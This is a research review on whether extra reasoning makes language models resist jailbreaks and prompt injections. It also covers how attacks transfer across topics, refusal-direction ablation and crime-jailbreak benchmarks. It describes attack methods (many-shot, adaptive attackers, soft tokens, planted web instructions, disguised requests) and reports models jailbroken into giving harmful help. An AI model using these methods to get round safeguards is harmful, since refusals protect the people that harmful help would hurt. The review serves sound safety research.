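The study used o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers asked the models to reason more or less, using the same method that improves their ordinary performance. They did not train the models against the attacks or, in the text experiments, warn them about the type of attack.

The wrong answers that the attacker wanted on mathematics problems take different amounts of work. A model can output 42 without solving the problem, but to output the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, it has to solve the problem first.

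The measure of attack effort depended on the attack:

- Many-shot attacks fill the input with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Effort is the length of the examples.
- In the automated adaptive attack, a second language model learns from each failure and tries again, up to 25 times. Effort is the number of attempts.
- Soft-token attacks directly optimise the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to its internals. Effort is the number of optimisation steps or of soft tokens.
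- Web injections plant instructions in a page that the model reads. Effort is the number of planted instructions.

Each of these experiments gives a grid of attack success rates, one for each combination of reasoning and attack effort. If reasoning protects the model, these rates should fall as reasoning increases and attack effort stays the same.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | Who or what judged success | Effect of more reasoning |
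|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication and MATH problems | 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer | Comparison with the target number | Success usually fell towards zero |
| Rule-following | A breach of a clear rule set by OpenAI | A check against the rule | Success fell |
| Web questions with planted instructions | A fixed codeword | A neural network that always agreed with human evaluators | Success fell to zero in most settings |
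| Misuse requests with fixed jailbreaks | A harmful answer | The StrongREJECT grader | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Misuse requests with an adaptive attacker | A harmful answer | The StrongREJECT grader | Little change; the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level |
| Forbidden content, with human attackers | A policy violation | Expert human judges | Attempts per success rose from 11.0 to 22.6 |

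On mathematics, when the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, attack success first rose with more reasoning and then fell, probably because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. Extra reasoning helped against soft tokens in nearly every task, but an attacker with enough unrestricted soft tokens still succeeded almost every time. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. That combination could be common in law and strategy, where a good answer takes a lot of work but an attacker may only need to change a "yes" to a "no".

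In the charts for the automated attacker, the horizontal axis shows the reasoning used in a whole run of attempts, and a run ends at the first success. If the figure is a total, failed runs would appear to involve more reasoning simply because they lasted longer. The many-shot charts do not have this problem, and they show the same decline on mathematics.

At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. A confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the error, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that asking a model to reason for longer makes attacks more likely to succeed.

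### What the human attackers found

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level. The average number of attempts per success, from the lowest level to the highest, was 11.0, 16.8, 15.6, 15.9 and 22.6.

If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is one divided by the average number of attempts per success. It therefore fell from about 9.1% at the lowest level to 4.4% at the highest. This is a useful improvement, but an attacker making 25 attempts would still have about a 68% chance of at least one success at the highest level, compared with 91% at the lowest. The three middle levels barely differ, and 20 successes per level are too few for precise averages.

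The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four levels. The success rate was 36% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Part of the gap may come from the prompts themselves, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked at higher levels, and the highest only on prompts that had worked at lower ones.

### Why the adaptive attacker kept succeeding

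For each misuse request, the automated attacker could write any prompt. The StrongREJECT grader compared the model's reply with the original request, which the model might not have seen. An attacker could therefore leave out the harmful purpose, get general information that the model's policy allows, and still receive credit for a violation. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to this mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than to a failure of the model. By their description of the task, an attack should count only if the reply violates the policy in the context of the prompt the model received.

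Some of their other results support this explanation. In the rule-following task, the attacker could also write any prompt, but the rule was clear, and attacks succeeded less often when the model reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also helped against the human attackers, whose attempts were judged by experts.

The fixed StrongREJECT suite used the same grader as the adaptive attack. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 misuse requests and scored the model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request. Robustness improved almost steadily with longer reasoning, so the grader can detect an improvement on misuse requests. A fixed jailbreak usually keeps the harmful request in some form, so the grader and the model are less likely to be judging different requests.

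This evidence is indirect, however. Zaremba and colleagues show a few sample replies but don't report how many of the scored successes their policy actually allowed. They also called the many-shot results on misuse requests ambiguous only after seeing that reasoning had not helped and looking at the replies. Using ambiguity to explain why reasoning did not help is circular if the tasks count as ambiguous because it did not help. Many-shot attacks on the original requests succeeded less than 5% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but success reached 25% on a reworded set.

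An attack success rate (ASR) that does not fall could mean the defence failed, the rule was unclear or the score was wrong. To find out which, a tester could give several experts the policy, the prompt and the model's reply. If the experts agree that the reply breaks the policy, the defence failed. If they disagree after careful reading, the rule is unclear. If they agree that the policy allows the reply, the score was wrong.

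All three can occur in the same experiment. Suppose a grader counts 40 successes in 100 attacks at each of two settings, low and high reasoning. At low reasoning, the experts find that 20 of these 40 are clear violations, 10 are disputed and 10 are permitted. At high reasoning, they find 5 clear violations, 15 disputed replies and 20 permitted ones. The ASR is 40% both times, but clear violations have fallen by three-quarters.

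A reply that the policy permits could still help someone do harm. In that case the policy has a gap, and more reasoning by the model may not help close it.

### Applying a rule and writing one

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely. The model must be able to separate trusted instructions from other text. Rules must exist that cover the case. The model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers claim only that extra reasoning helps the model apply the rules.

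They compare the model to a judge to make this point. More time may help a judge apply a clear statute correctly, but it does not supply a provision that the legislators left out. The comparison is less exact in practice because judges often have to decide cases that no statute clearly covers. In such cases, more time may well improve the reasons they give without leading them to agree.

A task can have a clear rule even when the question is contested. Suppose a model has to advise on a disputed eviction and is instructed to ignore a note that the landlord has added to the file. People may disagree about who should win, but the rule about the note is as clear as the one in the arithmetic experiments, so longer reasoning might protect the model in much the same way. If the landlord instead submits a one-sided legal argument that the model is supposed to consider, the model has no rule for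 how far to be persuaded, and the arithmetic results give little reason to expect that longer reasoning would help.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of clarity, because the tasks also differed in other ways. On mathematics, the attacker controlled one marked section of a prompt that stated the rule, and the goal was to change an answer. On misuse requests, the attacker wrote the whole prompt to bypass a refusal, and the rule had to come from the model's training. The rule-following task removes the difference in how much of the prompt the attacker controls, so it is the best comparison in the study. To test clarity alone, researchers would have to keep the attack and the request the same and change only how precisely the rule is written.

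### Later tests on tasks with a clear rule

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reported the closest replication, which used 12 open models, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time), cut the reasoning off at the limit, and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

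In one task, the models had to follow a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one planted in the data. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time at the smallest reasoning limit and about 75% at the largest. In another task, its success at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. The prompts in the first task told the models not to follow planted instructions, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped the models recognise and obey this direction.

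Newer models can also benefit greatly from longer reasoning. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an environment that steers them away from the best purchase. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but scored 48.3% at high. The rates are all consistent with 60 trials per setting, which would make the difference between GPT-5.5's medium and high scores a single purchase.

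The benefit was much smaller against a trained attacker. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a language model trained to plant instructions attacked agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. The success rate for a single attempt was 19.4% at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, it fell only from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so one trained against high effort might do better. Longer reasoning therefore may not bring attack success on clear tasks close to zero, at least within the range these settings cover.

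Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy on a question with an obvious answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two objects after adding irrelevant mathematics or code to the question. With irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the researchers ranked five replies to each question by length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractions was about 70% for the shortest replies and 30% for the longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

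These distractions were not attacks, and the models had no instruction to ignore them. In the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, the model could use its reasoning to return to an explicit instruction about which text to disregard. A legal file or strategy briefing usually contains material of uncertain relevance and no such instruction. With these documents, more reasoning could lead a model to give irrelevant material too much weight, even if it would resist a planted command.

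Images are another exception. A picture in a classification test has a known label, but attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. In their experiments, an open model gained little from longer reasoning until they trained its image-processing component to withstand attacks. They tested the idea only on models that process images, but if it also holds for text, the benefit of reasoning could vary between subjects depending on the model's training data.

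### When the reasoning itself is a target

Longer reasoning also gives an attacker more text to exploit. If each token of reasoning has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, given that no earlier token has done so, the total chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness consistently fell as the reasoning got longer. This matters if an attacker wants secrets or dangerous information and can read the reasoning, but it matters less if the attacker wants to change a verdict, which is in the final answer.

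A model that uses tools while it reasons can do damage before it gives an answer. In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues found that the open model Phi-4-reasoning resisted all attacks with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compared four agents with and without thinking. Thinking consistently made attacks through code and tool results more successful, but its effect on attacks through the user's instructions varied by model. For Kimi-K2, it reduced the success of these attacks by 2 to 16 percentage points.

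### Later tests on harmful requests

The evidence on harmful requests is more mixed. Wu and colleagues found that refusal rates changed little as they raised the reasoning limit. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, refused about 70% of the requests with a limit of either 100 or 16,000 tokens. They suggest, as Zaremba and colleagues did, that ambiguity limits the value of reasoning on such requests. But they tested the requests without an adaptive attacker, so they did not replicate the experiment in which more reasoning failed to help.

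Several studies instead switched a model's thinking on and off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on plain harmful requests. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase for the largest model was not statistically significant. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found increases of 3.3 to 10.6 points when Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were given 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreaks. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) also found that thinking made open and closed models easier to jailbreak.

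Model size may influence how longer reasoning affects attacks, but studies have found different patterns. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and the smallest and largest ones less safe. The studies used different requests and scoring methods, which could explain some of the differences.

The range of reasoning lengths a study compares also matters. Wu and colleagues always allowed at least 100 tokens, while the on-off studies compared some reasoning with none. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested intermediate lengths on three DeepSeek-R1 models. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell as the researchers shortened the reasoning from 1,024 tokens to none. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when the reasoning was extremely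 short or absent. A study that always allowed at least 100 tokens could easily miss such a drop.

Attack success can rise because a model has become more willing to answer prompts in general, even if it recognises harmful requests as well as before. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Thinking tended to make three of the models comply more often with both kinds of prompt, and made GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, refuse more often. It mostly changed how willing the models were to answer, and did not consistently improve their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Measuring ASR on harmful prompts alone would not reveal this.

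Ri and colleagues also found that the models' decisions to refuse or comply were largely fixed before they wrote any visible reasoning. A simple classifier predicted the final decision from a model's internal state at that point with 76% to 88% accuracy, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. Once the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations usually led to the same decision. This may explain why extra reasoning can be less useful for refusals than for arithmetic, where later steps can correct an earlier mistake.

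*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also suggests that thinking helps GPT-OSS resist attacks. It tested the larger GPT-OSS-120B against attacks that control the start of the model's reply. On one set of harmful requests, the attacks never succeeded when the model used slow thinking, but succeeded 35.2% of the time in its fast mode.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter as much as its length. In one test in *RAPO* (2026), safety considerations made up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak succeeded. This is only a correlation, and a model that is already going to refuse would naturally write more about safety. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that the type of attack could also explain the conflicting results, since studies that find harm from reasoning often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while studies that find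 a benefit use general ones. That cannot explain the increases Latif and colleagues found using plain requests.

### Reasoning effort on moral dilemmas

None of these experiments varied a model's reasoning while attacking its verdict on a contested question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) comes closer in subject but did not involve an attack. The researchers had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, choose an option in each of 18 dilemmas, 40 times per dilemma at each effort setting. Of the 720 replies at each setting, none showed visible reasoning at low or medium effort, and 24 did at high.

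The effort setting had no detectable effect on the model's choices, but the model hardly reasoned, so this is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. An attack experiment on the same dilemmas could have the same problem. If attacks succeeded equally often at low and high effort, a tester might conclude that reasoning gives no protection on moral questions, even though almost all the answers came without visible reasoning. The tester would need to record how much the model actually reasoned, or use an open model and force its reasoning to a set length, as Wu and colleagues did.

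## Why an attack may work on many topics

Suppose a developer instructs a model to refuse mathematics questions, and a jailbreak gets it to answer anyway. Whether the same jailbreak would work on a model that refuses to give moral advice depends on why it worked on mathematics. If it weakens refusal in general, the topic should matter little, but if it exploits a gap in how the model learned to refuse mathematics questions, it may fail on moral advice.

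To explain why an attack may work on many topics, researchers have studied safety training, models' internal activity, and how attacks perform on different kinds of harmful request. An attack that works well on one kind of harmful request usually works well on others. But this evidence concerns attacks that get models to help with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and attacks that change a model's answers to medical or legal questions may work differently.

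### Two weaknesses in safety training

In an early explanation, *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traced jailbreaks of the leading models of the time to two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attack can make these objectives compete, for example by asking for a style of reply that leaves no room for a refusal. The conflict doesn't depend on the request's topic, so the attack should work about equally well on any two topics that the model refuses equally firmly.

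Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns to read many kinds of text in its early training, while the examples that later teach it to refuse cover far fewer. The model may understand a harmful request in a rare language or a cipher without having learned to refuse requests in that form. An attack that uses such a form should work on any topic, as long as the model can still understand the request.

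Safety training can also have gaps in the topics it covers. If a developer supplies thousands of refusal examples about weapons and very few about insurance fraud, a weak attack might succeed on fraud and fail on weapons. Mismatched generalisation can therefore explain both attacks that work on every topic and attacks that work on only one.

Both explanations are easier to apply to an attack that has already worked than to use for prediction. To predict how well an attack will work on moral advice, a tester would need to know how many refusal examples dealt with that topic and in what forms, which developers seldom publish. Models have also changed since 2023. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that several newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones, though none resists all of them.

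### A shared signal for refusal

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model updates layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies refusal. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions, did the same for a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

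$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A difference between averages could be a by-product with no influence on refusal, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing it. According to the summary in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), removing the direction restored abilities that the models were supposed to suppress, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

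If a model recognizes harmful topics separately but refuses them all through one shared signal, a jailbreak that suppresses that signal should work on every refused topic. A jailbreak that makes a request look harmless acts earlier, on the model's recognition of the topic, and may work only where the topic is easy to disguise.

When researchers instruct a model to refuse a topic, its refusals may use the same internal signal as the refusals developers train into it. According to *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), Zheng and colleagues found that safety instructions in a prompt shift a model's activations in a direction associated with more refusal. An instruction to refuse mathematics might have the same effect, although mathematics is harmless and the instructions in that study were about harm.

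The averaging method is good at finding a signal shared across topics but poor at finding signals for single topics, which matters for transfer. If the harmful instructions cover weapons, fraud and harassment, the average keeps what these topics have in common and dilutes what is specific to each. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that can each control refusal. These directions might each respond to different topics, or they might all respond to every topic.

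A more direct test would use a model that refuses both mathematics and moral advice. Researchers could calculate a direction from the mathematics refusals alone, remove it, and count how many moral questions the model still refuses, then repeat the test with the topics swapped. If the model still refused most moral questions without the mathematics direction, the two topics would have at least partly separate signals, and an attack's success on one would be weak evidence that it would work on the other.

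Even a single signal shared across topics would not guarantee that an attack transfers between them, because writing a prompt is different from changing a model's activations directly. A written jailbreak might suppress the signal for a short algebra problem but not for a long account of a family dispute.

### Different attacks may use different weaknesses

Kirch and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks overcome refusal in the same way. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the end of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

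The researchers next trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks at a time and tested them on the one left out. Mean accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

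The contrast could also have arisen because a probe learned to recognise each attack and predict its usual result, which would work well on familiar attacks and fail on new ones. The usual results differed greatly between attacks. On the Mistral model, the median success rate was 26%, but one attack exceeded 90%.

This can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also used the probes to decide how to alter the models' activations, then gave the models 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Changes meant to increase compliance nearly doubled the baseline attack success rate (ASR), and changes meant to reduce it worked about as well as extra safety training. The probes had evidently detected something that influences refusal, even if not all attacks share it.

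The study varied the attack but kept the pool of requests the same, so it did not test whether an attack that works on one topic also works on another. Its results are a reason not to use one attack's success on mathematics to predict a different attack's success on moral advice. Researchers could investigate transfer between topics by training the probes on some topics and testing them on others, with every attack in both sets.

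Xu and colleagues found that in an early layer of a model, successful prompts from each attack method formed their own cluster of activations. In a deep layer, the jailbreaks as a group lay in a separate region from harmless prompts. Different attacks might therefore affect the model differently at first and have a similar effect in the end. But jailbreaks tend to be longer and stranger than ordinary prompts, which could separate the two groups in a deep layer even if the attacks exploited no common weakness.

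### What transfer between models implies for topics

Angell and colleagues measured transfer between models, not between topics. They combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful instructions to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average judge score of the ten replies, and its success as the highest score. They calculated how well strength on one model predicted success on another.

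One study measured how similar two models are by giving both 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how closely the two sets of neighbours matched. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer.

The researchers then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more successful on the model it had imitated. The training data included none of the imitated model's replies to harmful requests, which suggests that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text generally. This mildly supports transfer between topics, because a weakness in general representation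 is less likely to be confined to one subject.

However, the measure of transfer pools all 313 instructions. If two models both answer mild requests and refuse severe ones, strength on one model will predict success on the other even if no attack has any effect. Researchers could use the same replies to study topics more directly by sorting the instructions by subject, ranking the 33 strategies within each subject on a single model, and checking whether the rankings agree. The published results of a benchmark about crime allow a rough version of this comparison.

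### Attack results for different crimes

In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 630 questions asking for help with 76 types of crime. They took the types from California law, earlier jailbreak benchmarks and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law. They grouped the crimes by whether they were against persons, property, society or animals. They tested 16 models with up to ten versions of each question, including the original wording without an attack.

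A language model scored each reply from 1, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 5, for detailed harmful help. The table gives mean scores for some of the models and attacks. The "fixed instructions" attack adds the same text to each request to control the style of the reply. The persuasion attack rewrites the request with arguments such as appeals to authority, and TAP uses another model to rewrite it repeatedly.

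| Model and attack | Persons | Property | Society | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, no attack | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, fixed instructions | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, TAP | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, no attack | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, persuasion | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, TAP | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| o1, persuasion | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
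| o1, TAP | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

(The Gemini scores are for its setting that blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe.)

These scores are averages on a scale, so they don't measure how often the attack succeeded. A mean of 3 could come from replies that all give partial help, or from equal numbers of refusals and fully harmful answers. For Gemini with fixed instructions, scores on crimes against persons had a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.8. The largest possible standard deviation with that mean is about 2.0, so most replies must have been near one end of the scale or the other.

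The choice of attack affected the scores much more than the category of crime did. On GPT-4o, the overall mean score ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 depending on the attack. For a given model and attack, the four categories rarely differed by more than one point.

Attacks that did well in one category also did well in the others. Across the ten versions of the questions on Gemini 1.0 Pro, the correlation between any two categories is between 0.93 and 0.98, calculated from the published means. On GPT-4o, it is 0.99 for persons and animals. This comes close to measuring transfer between topics, since the model stays the same and each attack has the same budget in every category. However, the correlations depend heavily on a few very strong attacks, and all four categories contain requests that a model should refuse for similar reasons.

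Differences between topics are also harder to see when scores are near either end of the scale. Without an attack, GPT-4o refused nearly everything, and under TAP it gave harmful help with nearly everything. The differences show up more at intermediate attack strengths, so a tester who used only the strongest attack could wrongly conclude that topic never matters.

No category was weakest across all models and attacks. Crimes against animals had the lowest score on Gemini with fixed instructions but the highest on GPT-4o and o1 with persuasion. *LJ-Bench* states in its abstract that models are more vulnerable on harm to society than on harm to individuals, but its detailed results are less uniform. Gemini models usually scored highest on property crimes, and most open models scored lower on crimes against society than on crimes against persons or property.

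Tseng and colleagues also found that, under most attacks, models gave more harmful help with three crime types that earlier benchmarks had left out. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if developers train models mainly on well-known kinds of harmful request. But three types is a small sample, and the questions about them may have been milder.

### How many questions stand behind each category

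The 76 types of crime in *LJ-Bench* average about eight questions each, and some have far fewer. Tseng and colleagues single out false imprisonment and human trafficking as a weak point of GPT-3.5, but they list only two questions for that type. Genocide and war crimes, which often appear among the highest scores, also have two. Small groups easily end up at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance. The researchers ran each attack three times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's replies but does not make two questions representative of a crime.

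*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. For one attack on one model, a single reply therefore changes a category's attack success rate (ASR) by 10 percentage points. If five of the ten attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. The ASRs of two categories would have to differ greatly to show which category was more vulnerable.

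Chu and colleagues also sent the questions without any attack, and 39% of them still counted as successes on Llama 3. Some topics may therefore have high success rates because the model never refused them firmly. To compare the effect of an attack on two topics, a tester needs each topic's success rate without an attack.

Xu and colleagues tested the stability of attacks on six kinds of harm, but with only two questions for each. Their scores measure how much the outcome varied over ten attack prompts, so a score of zero can mean ten successes or ten failures. The scores are useful for judging an attack's reliability but not for ranking the six kinds of harm by how often attacks succeed.

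### Requests about crime are not questions of law

The categories in *LJ-Bench* come largely from criminal law, but its questions test whether a model refuses to help someone commit a crime. A question about embezzlement, for instance, would be how to take an employer's money. A question in a test of legal reasoning might be whether a bookkeeper who took money and intended to repay it is guilty of embezzlement, which models will usually answer without a jailbreak.

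A high score on the embezzlement questions does not measure how well the model applies the law under attack or how easily an attacker could change its verdict. Tseng and colleagues required questions whose answers could rest on verifiable facts, which excludes most disputed points of law.

### The attacker's own knowledge

Many attacks use a second model to write or revise the jailbreak, so success may depend on that model's knowledge. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) paired many attacking models with many targets and compared attack success with the attackers' scores on a broad academic test. More capable models were better attackers. The attackers' scores in social-science subjects predicted success better than their scores in technical subjects did.

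An attack may work on many topics because it depends on persuasion, which may draw on some of the same abilities as psychology and related subjects. If so, an attacker would not need to know much mathematics to get a model to answer mathematics problems, and the same skill should also work on requests for moral advice. But the evidence is a correlation among attacking models, and a model that scores well in one subject usually scores well in others. The correlation also concerns the subjects the attacker knows, not the subject of the request, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer between topics.

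### Refused mathematics and refused moral advice

A researcher could use the same method to make one copy of a model refuse mathematics and another copy refuse moral advice, much as Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse mathematics or biology. If an attack then got the first copy to answer 60% of the mathematics problems, whether to expect similar success on the second copy would depend on how the attack works.

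| Why the attack works on mathematics | Prediction for moral advice |
|---|---|
| It sets the instruction to refuse against another instruction | About 60%, if the model holds to both refusals equally firmly |
| It uses a form of text, such as a cipher, that refusal training did not cover | About 60%, if the model reads moral questions in that form as well as it reads mathematics |
| The refusal training covered mathematics poorly | Higher or lower than 60%, depending on how well the training covered moral advice |
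| It suppresses a refusal signal that all topics share | About 60%, if it suppresses the signal equally well in both kinds of question |
| It suppresses a signal specific to mathematics | Little or no success |
| It disguises the topic | Depends on which topic is easier to disguise |

If different attacks exploit different features, as Kirch and colleagues concluded, the 60% applies only to that attack. A cipher's success on mathematics would be weak evidence of how well a role-play attack would work on moral advice.

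Moral advice could be an easier target than mathematics for attacks that disguise the request. A mathematics problem must keep its numbers and the relations between them, so it remains recognisable as mathematics. A user who wants moral advice can instead ask about etiquette, or about what a character in a novel should do, and still learn nearly everything he wanted to know.

The boundary of the refused topic is also less clear for moral advice. Almost everyone would call long division mathematics, but the model may not treat a question about telling a sister an unwelcome truth as a moral one. Suppose the first copy refuses 99% of mathematics problems without an attack, and the second refuses only 80% of moral questions. An attack that does nothing would then appear to succeed 1% of the time on mathematics and 20% of the time on moral advice. The comparison would be fairer on questions that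 each copy reliably refuses without an attack.

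## What counts as success when there is no answer key

If a researcher trains a model to refuse to give moral advice and then attacks it, she can count how often it gives advice anyway. She doesn't need to know whether the advice is good, so the success rate for refusal bypass means the same thing in ethics as in mathematics. Measuring how an attack affects the quality of the answers is much harder without an answer key.

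### What a tester can still count

Suppose a model gives verdicts on 100 moral dilemmas, and an attack changes 30 of the verdicts. The tester can count the changes, but without correct answers she cannot calculate a jailbreak tax or tell how many verdicts got worse. Some may have improved. In contrast, when Zaremba and colleagues made a model give the right answer plus one, every change was an error.

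Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, treat a checker as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns an outcome. In mathematics, the same answer always gets the same outcome, but in a task that depends on preference, the outcome comes from a probability distribution. This is because annotators differ, and one judge may score the same answer differently on two occasions.

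Testers use substitutes for an answer key, such as court rulings, expert opinion, surveys and later results. Each works for some questions but gives wrong scores for others.

### Settled law and hard cases

Many legal questions have answers that no competent lawyer would dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* gives the example of someone who buys a faulty mobile phone at a shop in London. The buyer has a right to have the seller repair or replace it, and the courts will enforce that right. If an attack makes a model deny this, a tester can mark the answer wrong about as confidently as an error in arithmetic.

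In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why other legal questions are less settled. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses. Whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear, because the people who made the rule never considered how much peace and quiet to give up for children's play. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of law. A judge can give good reasons for a decision about the toy car, but Hart thought the decision is in effect a choice.

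Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued instead in *No Right Answer?* (1978) that a legal question may have a right answer even when lawyers disagree about it. He imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and two men who sign a contract on a Sunday. Lawyers disagree about whether the day alone makes the contract sacrilegious. But they treat any contract as either valid or not valid, and a judge has a duty to enforce it if it is valid and to refuse if it is not.

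The usual objection is that a legal claim can't be true if rational people could still reject it after learning all the physical facts and all the facts about what people did and thought. Dworkin replied that this assumes no other facts could make it true. He compared law to a discussion among readers of *David Copperfield* about things Dickens never stated. One claim about David may explain the events of the novel better than its opposite, even if sensible readers still disagree. Similarly, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. Some questions about David, such as his blood type, have no answer because nothing in the novel bears on them. Dworkin thought that legal questions without answers are rare in a mature legal system.

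The two men also disagreed about what judges do when no rule settles a case. Shapiro (2007), in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, describes one of Dworkin's examples, a 1960 case in which a New Jersey court held a car maker liable for an injury even though the plaintiff had signed a waiver. No explicit rule allowed the court to ignore the waiver, and it relied instead on broader principles, including a special obligation of car makers towards the public. For Dworkin, this showed that the law can bind a judge even when no rule clearly applies. According to Shapiro, the underlying issue is whether the content of the law depends only on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, or also on moral ones.

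Some of Dworkin's arguments have met strong objections. He argued that anyone who bases law on social facts alone must treat a legislature's silence about an act as a declaration that the act is lawful. *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) replies that silence and a declaration are different, and that a judge has discretion when the legislature is silent.

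A tester does not have to settle this debate, because neither side provides an answer key. If Hart is right, a model that changes its verdict about the toy car may have swapped one defensible choice for another. Even if Dworkin is right and one of the two verdicts is probably wrong, the tester cannot prove which. She can still score the clear cases, which Hart pointed out exist even under a standard as vague as a "fair rate" for a vital service. A price that holds the public to ransom is plainly unfair, so an attack that makes a model call it fair has caused an error.

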